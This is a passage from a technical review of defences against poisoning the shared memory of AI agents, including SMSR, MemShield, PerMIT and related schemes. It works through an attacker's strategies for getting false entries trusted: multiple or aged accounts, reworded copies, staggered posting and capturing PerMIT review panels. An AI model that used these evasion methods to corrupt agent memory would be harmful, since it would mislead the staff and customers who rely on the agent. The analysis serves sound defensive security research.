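SMSR's second part is meant to defend against that employee. The agent retrieves 20 signed candidates and answers five times, each time using five candidates picked at random from all 20. A second model, the judge, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the agent returns an answer with the most common label.

The bound on the attacker's success comes from counting the samples that contain a false entry. Let m be the number of candidates, t the number of hostile ones and k the sample size, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that a sample contains no hostile entry is

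c = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k).

With one hostile entry among 20, c is 15/20, because the entry is equally likely to be any of the 20 and 15 of them stay out of the sample. Each run therefore has a 25% chance of including it. Sharma assumes the worst, that every run that includes a hostile entry gives the attacker's answer. The attacker then needs at least three such runs out of five, which has a probability of

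10(1 − c)³c² + 5(1 − c)⁴c + (1 − c)⁵.

For c = 0.75 the three terms are 0.088, 0.015 and 0.001, which add up to 10.4%. The table continues the calculation. Sharma gives the first three bounds, and the last two come from the same formula.

| Hostile entries among 20 candidates | Chance that a sample contains one | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |
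| 4 | 72% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 81% | 94.7% |

The samples are random, so a hostile entry among the 20 gains nothing from matching the question more closely. Imitating the wording of a likely question therefore gives an attacker much less advantage, although it still helps more entries reach the 20.

The proof has a gap. It assumes that a label needs at least three runs to win, but the procedure takes the most common label. If two of the five answers are malicious, two are correct and one is neither, the malicious and correct labels tie. With one hostile entry, exactly two runs include it 26% of the time, so a system that settled ties in the attacker's favour could exceed the bound. The operator can fix this by requiring three matching labels and having the agent decline to answer otherwise.

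More runs help only while most samples are clean. Going from five runs to seven lowers the bound for one hostile entry to 7.1%, but raises the bound for three hostile entries from 68% to 71%.

### Counting accounts instead of entries

t is the number of entries, regardless of who wrote them, so an insider with one account can raise the bound from 10% to 68% by writing three versions of the false refund instruction. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-copies of existing entries. But a check for near-copies may miss three differently worded versions, and it may reject an honest correction that changes one number in an existing entry.

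A cap on candidates would be more direct. For each question, the system could keep only the best-matching entry from each account and fill the other places with entries from other accounts. The insider's three versions would then count as one, and the bound would return to 10%. SMSR's tags record the session, and one account can open many sessions, so the system would also have to record the account. The cap would disadvantage honest specialists, because if someone has split a procedure into three entries, only one would reach the agent.

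With this cap, t becomes the number of hostile accounts that have an entry among the candidates. Three such accounts bring the bound back to 68%. The attacker with 20 accounts at the company of 2,000 could fill all 20 places, since the false entries match the question better than the three honest ones. Every sample would then contain only false entries.

The operator could keep the bound near 10% by retrieving more candidates. The pool would need 21 candidates for one hostile entry, 39 for two and 57 for three, or about 19 per hostile entry. Sharma writes that with samples of five and five runs, five or more hostile entries defeat the method no matter how large the pool is, but the formula gives a bound below 10% for five hostile entries in a pool of 95. With 20 hostile entries, the formula would require a pool of 366.

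The company doesn't have 366 entries about refunds, so most of the pool would concern other subjects. A sample of five would include one of the three honest refund entries only about 4% of the time, and the agent would almost always have to say it didn't know.

This problem also arises without an attacker, because random sampling treats a lone true entry the same as a lone false one. If only one of 20 candidates contains the answer, the chance that at least three of the five samples include it is 10.4%. With three such entries, the chance is 68%. SMSR therefore suits facts that many entries repeat, but suppresses the uncommon knowledge that makes a shared memory most useful.

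### Results from an invented company

Sharma tested SMSR on 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company, such as its expense limits and its rules for keeping personal data. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the agent and the judge. The table gives the results for false entries written through valid accounts, with 450 trials for each measured rate. The false entries stated the claim directly in one version of the attack and paraphrased it in the other.

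| Honest entries in memory | Hostile entries | Bound | Success, direct | Success, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | not tested |
| 10 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.2% |

With sampling, one hostile entry succeeded 37.8% of the time in the small store and 8.0% of the time in the larger one. Without sampling, attacks on the small store succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Three hostile entries in the small store were nearly as effective as if there had been no defence. Sunil and colleagues had also found that honest memories reduce an attacker's success. Here the honest entries help simply by taking up places in the samples.

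The measured rates are close to the bounds, so the agent must have relied on a false entry nearly every time it received one. The rates for the paraphrased attacks slightly exceeded their bounds, but chance or ties between labels could explain differences of this size.

Sharma also tested an attacker who could only talk to the agent, which then wrote and signed the false entry itself. With 20 honest entries in memory, SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. In three of the 15 scenarios, the agent rejected the attacker's claim as implausible even without a defence.

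On ordinary questions with no attack, the agent answered 90% correctly without sampling and 85% with it. Sharma ran 80 such trials across four configurations, which suggests 20 questions for each, so the difference is probably a single question. Each question also takes ten model calls, five to answer and five to judge. Sharma estimates the cost at about a tenth of a cent per question.

### What the judge has to know

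SMSR needs a judge because answers that mean the same thing rarely use the same words. In an early version, the agent returned the answer whose exact text appeared most often. False answers tended to repeat one specific claim, while honest runs worded "I don't know" in different ways, so two identical false answers could beat three honest ones. In a single pass through the 15 scenarios, the attacker won 14 with this rule and two with the judge's labels.

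However, the judge needs the correct answer to label other answers correct or malicious. Each of Sharma's scenarios specified both the correct answer and the attacker's. A company using an agent has no list of correct answers, and if it did, the agent could answer from it. The procedure also makes little sense when the judge has the correct answer, because if three answers out of five are malicious, the agent returns one of them even though the judge has labeled it malicious.

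A second model agreed with the judge on 97.6% of 84 answers. This shows that the two models apply the labels in the same way, but not that either could recognise a false expense limit without being told the real one.

The judge could instead only group answers that mean the same thing, without deciding which group is right. If the agent gave an answer only when at least three of the five runs agreed on it, the bound would still hold, because one hostile entry would still have to appear in three samples. Sharma didn't test this version. With it, the agent would probably decline to answer more often, especially on subjects with few entries.

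### A-MemGuard: dropping the memory that disagrees

An earlier defence, *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has the agent reason separately from each retrieved memory and then drop the memories whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. The system stores the rejected reasoning as "lessons" and checks later plans against them, so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

Wei and colleagues report that this defense cut attack success by more than 95%, but that figure describes an early stage of the attack. With a hospital-records agent, success at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of attacks that achieved their final aim fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. Against a MINJA-style attack on multiple-choice questions, success fell from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini. In one hospital setting,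 accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 83% to 71%.

In Sharma's comparison on the larger store, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against an A-MemGuard-style defence and 8.0% of the time against SMSR. Unlike the published A-MemGuard, Sharma's version compares the agent's answers with and without memory, and uses the answer without memory if they differ. The model couldn't know an invented company's policies without memory, so the check always flagged the attacker's answer. It would presumably flag honest answers about those policies too, but Sharma doesn't report how often it did.

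The published version assumes that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious, much as SMSR's bound is useful only when t is small. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) defeated it in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* by adding forged entries that supported one another until they became the consensus. On a narrow subject such as refunds, three forged entries may be enough.

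### MemShield: entries that arrive together

If several false entries are much more dangerous than one, it makes sense to look for signs of coordination. MemShield calculates three such signs for each batch of retrieved entries. In Deshmukh and colleagues' example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. The agent retrieves four entries. One account wrote three of them within four seconds in a single session, answering yes each time. The fourth is an honest definition.

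| Sign | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | share of pairs written close together | 3 of 6 pairs, or 0.50 |
| Shared writers | 1 − (different writers / entries) | 1 − 2/4, or 0.50 |
| Shared context | largest share of entries with the same context tag | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |

MemShield combines the three values into a score between 0 and 1, with the most weight on context. It flags a batch that scores higher than about 95% of honest batches. The example scores 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags it without reading the text. If the score is below the threshold, a language model examines each entry and estimates whether it is malicious.

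Deshmukh and colleagues tested MemShield in 48 combinations of model, retrieval method and dataset. It flagged 99% of the poisoned batches. The language model alone caught 38% on average, and none when the model was Mistral-7B. The three signs alone also caught 99%, so the language model added almost nothing in these tests.

In these attacks, the attacker did not try to hide the coordination. Recall fell to 0.73 when the attacker rotated accounts, to 0.87 when they spread the entries out in time, and to 0.47 when they hid all three signs at once. Someone with 20 accounts can easily hide all three by posting from different accounts, on different days and in different conversations, and the main drawback is a delay of a few weeks.

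MemShield does not cover single hostile entries because all three signs depend on comparing entries with each other. SMSR does best in that case, so the two could work together, although neither team tested the combination. Both would still have trouble with three false entries posted weeks apart from separate accounts. SMSR's bound is then 68%, and MemShield would probably miss about half of such batches.

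### The cost of false alarms

MemShield flagged 9.6% of honest batches on average, and more than 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. In the *MemShield* workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das report that the system stays within a statistical limit of about 8.2%. That limit applies to the language model's decisions, but the signs of coordination are set to flag about 5% of honest batches by themselves, so the total can exceed the limit. With Mistral-7B, whose judgements caught nothing, MemShield still flagged 6.4% of honest batches.

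Suppose staff ask the agent 1,000 questions a day and one question retrieves a poisoned batch. At the average false-alarm rate, MemShield would raise about 96 false alarms for every real one. It would also flag useful work. A refund specialist who documents a new procedure in three entries during one session produces the same three values as the attacker in the sandwich example, and so gets the same score, 0.91.

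A test of a different defence suggests that some false alarms do little harm. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, used a language model to check every memory an agent retrieved from conversations that contained no attack. The model rejected 2.2% of the memories, but because each question retrieved ten, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 rejections found that two were justified. Accuracy still did not measurably fall, which may be because other memories often contained the same information. Such overlap is less likely when a company has only one entry on a subject.

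### Trust that depends on the source

Two other proposals from 2026 limit what an entry can do according to where it came from. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), the memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every new report. Each report is weighted by the trust in its source or the trust in its wording, whichever is lower, so an attacker cannot gain trust simply by sounding sure. When Singh wrote false reports in a confident style, a model that scored only the wording gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

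When a fact has two possible values, a report with trust r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). A report with trust 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and one with trust 0.2 divides them by four, so repeating a claim through a distrusted channel makes it less believable. In Singh's simulation, 50 false reports from a source rated 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted reports, while ten were enough to defeat a majority vote.

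When false reports have a trust above 0.5, each repetition adds support to the false claim. If the four true reports each have a trust of 0.9, they produce odds of 6,561 to 1. Attackers need 44 false reports at 0.55 to reverse those odds, but only five at 0.9. This is consistent with Singh's finding that the defence fails above about 0.55.

A company has to rate its own employees well above 0.5, or its memory couldn't learn from them. A dishonest employee therefore starts with high source trust and can make up the rest of the score with confident wording. Singh also assumes that someone has already assigned the right trust to every source. Rating a source too low also reduces accuracy, which fell from 100% to 54% when Singh sent true corrections through a channel rated 0.3.

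*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system that protects an agent's actions rather than its beliefs. The system labels each memory entry with the channel it came through, and only entries from users and trusted tools can lead to a consequential action, such as a payment, on their own. An action based on a web page or other outside material needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, or a user's one-time approval of that exact action. If the agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary keeps the page's label.

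In tests on eight models, direct attacks caused a harmful action 84% of the time without a defence and never with this one. The defence also allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. But when Louck let the attacker control two independent confirming sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources brought the rate back to zero.

The labels establish which channel an entry came through, so a lying employee's entry is correctly labeled "user" and can cause actions. An operator could avoid this by treating entries from other users as untrusted, and Louck lists another user's message among the things an attacker may control. But the agent would then need confirmation before acting on anything it had learned from a user's colleague.

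Even under this stricter rule, the attack in the refund example could still succeed. The new bank details come from an outside email, so the system would ask for confirmation before changing them, possibly from the employee handling the request. Louck's defence doesn't stop false memories from influencing the agent's answers, so the agent may already have told that employee that the call-back check no longer applies.

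## PerMIT: entries approved by a quorum of users

If an agent asks its user to confirm every doubtful entry, colleagues end up checking the same text one after another. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that records and counts these checks. Once a set number of accounts, called the endorsement quorum, have approved an entry, everyone's agent may use it without asking again.

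### From one user's check to a shared entry

In PerMIT, the model that plans and acts can't read text from outside sources, such as web pages or tool output. It receives only a reference to the text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text itself. Before the text can reach the first model or a sensitive tool, the software shows the user the exact words and their source, and the user accepts or rejects them. A language model can also make this decision for the user.

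A user can publish a text they have accepted. Other users' agents can then find it, but each of those users must still accept it before their agent relies on it. Every acceptance counts as one endorsement of that exact text for one tool, so endorsing a phone number for use in emails doesn't count towards using it in text messages. Each account can endorse an entry only once. PerMIT promotes an entry if, at the end of a waiting period, it has N endorsements and the endorsers come from a minimum number of different groups, such as organisations. Other users' agents can then use the entry with that tool without their users having to accept it first. PerMIT in its basic form counts every endorsement equally, whereas Credence gave more weight to people who vote alike.

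A single rejection during the waiting period freezes an entry's promotion. PerMIT flags the entry, though users can still accept it for themselves. The next people who want to use the entry and have never voted on it form a panel, which has 31 seats in the main set-up. Twenty acceptances lift the freeze, and twelve rejections remove the entry from the shared memory. A full panel always reaches one of these totals, because 19 acceptances and 11 rejections make only 30 votes. Panels have no deadline, so a disputed entry that few people need can stay frozen until PerMIT retires it.

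An attacker could use rejections to freeze good entries. PerMIT therefore lets each account start only one dispute per entry in each accounting period. An account loses the right to start disputes if panels keep overturning its rejections.

### The two ways a false entry can get through

Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that one attempt to promote a poisoned entry succeeds:

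(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(X ≥ m − s).

Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer who sees the entry rejects it, and f the number of accounts the attacker controls, of which s can sit on a panel. The panel has k seats and needs m acceptances to clear an entry. The number of honest panel members who wrongly accept the entry, X, follows a binomial distribution over k − s members, each of whom accepts with probability 1 − q. In the full version, q can differ between ordinary reviewers and panel members.

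The first term covers the case where nobody rejects the entry. The attacker's accounts supply f endorsements, so N − f honest people must accept it, and each makes that mistake with probability 1 − q. The second term covers the case where somebody rejects the entry but the panel clears it. The attacker's accounts supply s acceptances, so at least m − s honest panel members must wrongly accept it.

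In their main example, Jiang and colleagues set q to 0.6 and N to 10, and give the attacker two accounts, one of which can sit on a panel. Eight honest reviewers must then miss the poison, which has a probability of 0.4^8, or 0.07%. The panel clears the entry only if at least 19 of 30 honest members are wrong, which has a probability of 0.83%. The limit is the sum of these two probabilities, 0.90%.

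This limit holds however many people see the entry, because each new viewer may reject it as well as accept it. In simulations without a dispute procedure, the poisoned entry became almost certain to be promoted as more people saw it, because enough of them eventually accepted it.

The value of q has to describe the most easily fooled group the attacker can reach, which may be fooled much more often than the average employee. A reviewer who closes the window without deciding counts as having missed the poison. The limit also covers only one attempt to promote one exact text. If the attacker rewords the entry, PerMIT treats it as new, and people who accepted or rejected the old version can vote again. With 100 reworded versions, each with an independent 0.90% chance of approval, at least one would get through 59% of the time. PerMIT slows this down by limiting how many entries an account can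 submit in each period.

### When the attacker has as many accounts as the quorum

The table gives the two terms for different numbers of attacker accounts, assuming that honest reviewers spot the poison 80% of the time, the quorum is 14, and all the attacker accounts can sit on the 31-seat panel.

| Attacker accounts | First term: no rejection | Second term: panel clears the entry |
|---|---|---|
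| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.000009 |
| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

Each additional account replaces one honest check, which multiplies the first term by five. With 13 accounts, the attacker needs only one honest person to make a mistake. With 14, the attacker needs nobody else, and the proof guarantees no protection. A colleague might still reject the entry during the waiting period, but the proof can't rely on that.

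The attacker with 20 accounts at the company of 2,000 would do best to hold them back, because an account that has already endorsed an entry can't sit on its panel. If the attacker waits and a colleague rejects the false refund instruction, all 20 accounts can join the panel and supply the 20 acceptances themselves, as long as they vote before twelve colleagues reject the entry. Those acceptances also count as endorsements, so if a second rejection froze the entry again, the attacker would have no eligible accounts for the next panel. By then, though, the waiting period may be nearly over.

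The same accounts could remove true entries. One account rejects the entry that states the call-back check still applies, and twelve more vote against it on the panel. Jiang and colleagues' guarantees assume that the attacker can fill fewer than twelve panel seats, so they don't cover this attack.

The company could raise the quorum to 30, which would bring the first term back to 0.0000001 against 20 attacker accounts. But every true entry would then need 30 endorsements. If only six people in finance know the refund rules, their entry would reach the quorum only if 24 colleagues endorsed something they couldn't judge.

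The problem is worse for a public service, because f includes every account the attacker ever obtains. Jiang and colleagues write that no finite f exists where accounts are open to all or free. At ten cents each, 14 accounts would cost $1.40.

### Better reviewers and larger quorums

The quorum N appears only in the first term, so enlarging it has almost no effect on the total once that term is small. Better reviewers reduce both terms. The next table applies the formula to an attacker with two accounts, one of which can be on the panel.

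| Chance that a reviewer spots the poison | Limit with a quorum of 10 | Limit with a quorum of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.90% | 0.83% |
| 0.7 | 0.023% | 0.016% |

Doubling the quorum at q = 0.6 barely changes the limit, but raising q to 0.7 makes it about forty times smaller. So a company may gain more by giving reviewers the time and documents to check an entry than by asking more people to approve it.

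Jiang and colleagues tested the formula with five billion simulated promotion attempts, using nine attack strategies and values of q from 0.5 to 0.7. No strategy exceeded the limit, but attackers gained a lot by watching the votes. With 12 honest reviewers available, an attacker who reacted to the votes and stopped at the right moment succeeded about 43 times as often as one who showed the entry to all 12.

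In a simulation, 120 users shared 122 entries, two of them poisoned. Reusing promoted entries saved each user 2.36 approvals on average, or 38%. Raising the quorum from 3 to 14 required only 0.64 extra approvals per user. When ordinary reviewers spotted poison 40% of the time and panel members 60%, the larger quorum reduced the limit from about 61% to 1.0%. A larger quorum is therefore worth having while the first term is still large.

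Reviewers who mistakenly reject good entries also add work. The simulations assume that reviewers accept a good entry 90% of the time. The chance that ten in a row accept it is 35%, so about two in three good entries would receive a rejection before their tenth endorsement and need a panel. The panel would remove a good entry only about 0.01% of the time, but it would need 20 acceptances to clear one, and a rarely used entry may never get that many.

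### When reviewers make the same mistake

In simulations with correlated errors, the risks of promoting poison and of removing good entries both rose. The proof allows for correlation only if q is the chance that a reviewer spots the poison *after all the earlier reviewers have missed it*. Suppose each of ten reviewers would catch a typical false entry 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.0000001. If they all rely on the same outdated manual, and so succeed or fail together, the probability is 0.2.

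The false refund instruction could easily produce this kind of shared error. Most employees can't tell whether the call-back check still applies, so they would probably accept a plausible entry saying that it doesn't. If q were 0.1, 14 honest reviewers would all accept the entry 23% of the time, and after a rejection a panel of 31 would almost certainly clear it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that PerMIT can't guarantee that entries are true when reviewers can't recognise poisoned ones. They recommend drawing reviewers from different groups and, where language models do the reviewing, using different models.

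The panel can make this worse because each member judges the entry for the task they are doing. An instruction that is dangerous in the payments tool may look harmless to someone who wants to quote it in an email.

### Ninety agents and twelve payloads

Jiang and colleagues also tested PerMIT with groups of 12 to 90 AI agents that solved simulated customer problems for a phone company. The agents wrote entries about what they had learned and reviewed one another's entries, using a quorum of 10 and the 31-seat panel. The researchers submitted 12 entries containing malicious instructions, and PerMIT promoted none of them.

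This is encouraging, but if a fifth of such entries could get through, a test of 12 would still show no promotions about 7% of the time. The payloads were direct injections, which a reviewer may recognise more easily than a false statement about company policy. Nobody repeatedly reworded them to get past the reviewers, and the test as described had no attacker accounts voting for them. No reviewers were human, and all those in each run used the same family of models. The result also covers only promotion, not whether individual agents accepted a payload for their own use.

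The smallest groups could not have completed a panel. With 12 agents, there are too few voters to reach either 20 acceptances or 12 rejections, so a single rejection freezes an entry permanently.

The promoted entries helped new agents. In the 90-agent runs, scores on new tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.80 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 with Kimi K2.5, while GLM-5 already scored 0.96 and hardly improved. But agents that received all the shared entries, promoted or not, scored higher, at 0.88, 0.90 and 1.00 respectively. The quorum seems to have excluded some useful knowledge, although the two versions also differed in length and content. Shared entries brought no measurable gain in a similar test on banking tasks, where agents could already look up the answers in documents.

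### When ten approvals are one piece of evidence

A quorum counts accounts, but ten approvals that all rely on one document may provide little more evidence than the document itself. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of a company that may fail to pay its debts. Three analysts who separately studied its accounts, bank payments and suppliers provide much more evidence than three who all read the same credit report, even if both groups reach the same conclusion.

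Bara calls a report an epistemic sybil if it adds no information about the truth to the reports already received. In symbols,

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where Θ is the unknown truth, Z the new report, R the earlier reports, and I the amount of information that Z adds about Θ once R is known. The person who wrote Z may be real, honest and unaware that anyone else has used the same source.

Reports with a common source can still add something, because one reader may notice what another missed. Bara analyses a simple statistical model in which the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ. In this model, m reports are worth as much as

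m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent reports, and no number of them can be worth more than two.

Bara had a language model read invented documents and estimate an unknown value from them. A standard formula then combined the estimates as though they were independent and produced a range likely to contain the true value. The range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same source, because the formula had narrowed the range as though there were 32 sources. The problem disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate sources from one to 16.

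The model also tended to repeat its mistakes when it read the same source several times, with a correlation of 0.72 between its errors. Ten reviews of an entry by one model therefore provide far fewer than ten independent checks, and ten employees whose agents all use the same model may have a similar problem.

Bara proves that no method can reliably detect a common source from the reports alone, because two identical reports may come from separate observations or from one observation that somebody copied. A test of software that removes duplicates was consistent with this. Rewording the reports changed the average number of separate groups the software counted by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04, a difference that chance could explain.

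Provenance can help when the agent itself spread the information. If the log shows that eight of ten endorsers first got the claim from the agent's answers, the operator could count those eight endorsements as one. But the operator can't tell from the log whether the other two read the same email. The operator could also ask endorsers how they checked an entry. This would make honest endorsements more useful, but an attacker could invent ten different answers.

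### The same lie in different words

Even without a quorum, a model may treat several entries that agree as corroboration. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured how much the passages' wording matters. They gave a model ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six supported the same false answer, two supported the true one, and two were filler. The six false passages were almost identical in one version and worded differently in the other.

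| Model's response | Near-identical copies | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model gave the attacker's answer almost six times as often when the wording was varied. Copies with the same wording were still very harmful, because the model rarely gave the correct answer in either case. An attacker who only wants to stop an agent from answering correctly may not need to vary the wording.

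The simplest filter, a check for shared words, caught every group of copies but none of the reworded groups. Lee and Kim then tried a filter that compares embeddings. It caught all the copies at every setting, but it could catch most of the reworded passages only by also flagging honest ones.

| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
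| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting looks useful, but flagging a pair doesn't show that either text is false. An operator could instead use the filter to group entries and count each group as one vote. An honest pair would then lose one vote instead of being removed.

### Bought endorsements on GitHub

Jiang and colleagues were partly inspired by GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. They point to a set of instructions for coding agents by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which thousands of people adopted. In their view, people trusted it because of Karpathy's reputation and because thousands of users had given it a star, GitHub's button for liking or bookmarking a project.

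*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, less than 2% of the total. But these were concentrated where they could help buyers most. In July 2024, 16.7% of the projects that received at least 50 stars showed signs of an organised campaign.

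Sellers charged between $0.10 and $2 per star, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100, and some promised delivery within hours. One supposed blockchain application had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and contained code that stole cryptocurrency. By January 2025, 90% of the projects with suspected fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. He et al. infer from the names of the deleted projects that most of them probably spread malware.

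About 15% of the accounts in these fake-star campaigns also published code and looked fairly realistic. Some users trade stars with one another, and one company offered gifts to people who starred its project. A personhood credential wouldn't stop these people from starring a project without judging it on its merits. Colleagues in the company with 2,000 staff might similarly endorse each other's entries as a favour.

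Bought endorsements can also attract genuine ones. He et al. found that a 1% rise in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months the effect became slightly negative. They warn that other differences between projects could explain the pattern. PerMIT may be open to a similar effect because it lists undisputed entries in order of their endorsements, so an attacker's first few votes would make more people notice an entry. Hiding the running total from reviewers would at least keep those votes from influencing their judgement.

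GitHub has no equivalent of PerMIT's rejections or panels. A star also takes only one click, while a PerMIT endorsement normally comes from someone who is about to use the entry. Fake stars achieved little where GitHub or its users relied on other signals. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects with suspected campaigns appeared in the available records of GitHub's trending list, and about 70% of the software packages published by such projects had no other package depending on them. He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from people who actually use the software. A shared memory could likewise count an endorsement only after the endorser has used the entry and the result has held up.

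A small group of bought endorsers would be much harder to find than these campaigns. The researchers' software detected 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. But it looked for projects with at least 50 suspicious stars and for groups of at least 50 accounts that had acted together on ten or more projects. Fourteen accounts that endorse a single false entry would fall far below those thresholds.

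## One attacker against every mechanism

PerMIT, SMSR and the older systems are hard to compare because each limits something different. The table compares them against the same attacker, who holds 20 of a company's 2,000 accounts and wants the support agent to say that refunds no longer need a call-back check.

| Mechanism | What it limits | Information it needs | What the attacker spends | Where protection ends |
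|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | Accounts per person | An issuer that enrols each person once | As little as $30 per credential | When holders rent out accounts or lie |
| Beta score | An account's weight after bad acts | A verdict on each contribution | Harmless contributions | Until someone recognises the lie |
| EigenTrust | A group's share of all trust | A few accounts known to be honest | Useful work for colleagues | On narrow subjects, or if one of those accounts is hijacked |
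| Credence | The weight of voters who disagree with the user | Many votes on the same items | Copied votes | On subjects where the user has never voted |
| SybilLimit, SumUp | Fake accounts (about ten) or votes (about one) per attack edge | Who trusts whom | Winning real people's trust | When every account has real colleagues |
| Influence Limiter | Total net damage | The truth about each rating before the next | About 15 correct ratings per account | When one lie costs more than many small favours |
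| DSybil | Bad items per user | Each user's verdicts, and voters with the same taste | Votes that users later find helpful | When one bad item is enough |
| Community Notes | One-sided support | Many ratings and a lasting division | A voting history for each side | At about four accounts per side |
| SMSR | Chance of a wrong answer | How many candidate entries are hostile | One entry per account | At two or three hostile entries among 20 |
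| MemShield | Entries written together | Time, account and context of each entry | A few weeks of waiting | When accounts post separately, or only one posts |
| PerMIT | Chance that a false entry gets promoted | The attacker's number of accounts and the reviewers' skill | Accounts and rewordings | When the attacker's accounts reach the quorum |

The company most wants a limit on the money it loses, but no mechanism in the table provides one. The Influence Limiter comes closest, but it limits prediction error without accounting for how much money an error loses.

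### Fresh accounts, aged accounts and one insider

We can compare the mechanisms more directly by checking whether the agent ends up relying on the false entry. The result depends on the kind of accounts the attacker has.

The first attacker has 20 new accounts with no history. The second has 20 aged accounts, each with 100 harmless contributions, that post on different days. Both attack the refund question, on which the memory already holds three honest entries. The third attacker is an insider, a refund specialist with one account and an excellent record, who writes a single false entry on a subject nobody else has covered, such as how to refund customers of a firm the company has just bought.

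| Mechanism | 20 fresh accounts | 20 aged accounts | One insider, one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score | Fail | Succeed | Succeeds |
| EigenTrust | Fail: no trust yet | Succeed | Succeeds |
| SumUp | Fail if nobody trusts them | Succeed with up to 20 votes | Succeeds if nobody objects |
| Influence Limiter | Fail: total damage of 0.1 | Succeed | Succeeds |
| Community Notes | Delayed: no voting history | Succeed with eight accounts | Needs seven honest votes |
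| SMSR, one entry per account | Succeed | Succeed | At most a 10% chance |
| PerMIT | No guarantee | No guarantee | Fails if colleagues recognise the lie |

The Beta score, EigenTrust and the Influence Limiter work well against fresh accounts but poorly against aged ones. Under the Beta score, a fresh account has a weight of 0.67, which lowers a false entry's ranking score from 0.90 to 0.60, below the honest entries at about 0.79. After 100 harmless contributions, the weight rises to 0.99 and the false entries take all five places. Under the Influence Limiter, 20 accounts need about 300 correct ratings in total to reach full influence, which is a few weeks' work for an attacker planning a large fraud.

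The ranking is reversed for SMSR and PerMIT. Neither uses an author's record, so ageing the accounts makes no difference, and 20 accounts are enough to defeat either. They do best against the insider because neither lets a single account decide an answer. However, SMSR suppresses an honest specialist's lone entry as often as an insider's.

The insider defeats most of the other mechanisms because a single account with no earlier lies gives them little to detect. Even after someone recognises the false entry, one bad act barely lowers a Beta score built on 100 good ones. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that neither signatures nor filters that flag unusual entries help.

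### A combined design for the support agent

No single mechanism stops all three attackers, but the company could combine five measures.

The server could start by signing every entry together with the account that caused it. Sharma's tests support this step against outsiders, but its main use here is to allow later removal.

Next, the agent would answer from random samples, as in SMSR, and consider at most one entry per account for each question. The insider's calculated chance of success is then near 10%, but nobody has tested the cap on a working agent.

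The company could also make weight grow slowly, starting new accounts with almost none and adding more only when payment records or the finance department confirmed an entry. A record built on trivial subjects would count for a hundredth as much on refunds. The Influence Limiter's proof supports this rule only where contributions are judged promptly, so its benefit for an agent's memory is an inference.

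The fourth measure is a stricter standard of evidence for actions. Before the software made a payment, changed bank details or switched off a check because of an entry, it would require confirmation from a source that contributors can't write to, such as a call to the phone number in the customer's file.

Good experimental evidence supports this kind of barrier. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which entries the agent used to write each new one, and blocks sensitive actions that rely on anything descended from an outside source. In six banking tests in a deliberately vulnerable set-up, attacks succeeded every time with no defence or with signatures alone, but never with the barrier. However, repeated rewriting can weaken the recorded links. In one of the paper's settings, a link's strength falls from 0.90 at the first rewriting to 0.22 at the fifth, so a system that ignored links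 below 0.30 would miss the link at the fifth.

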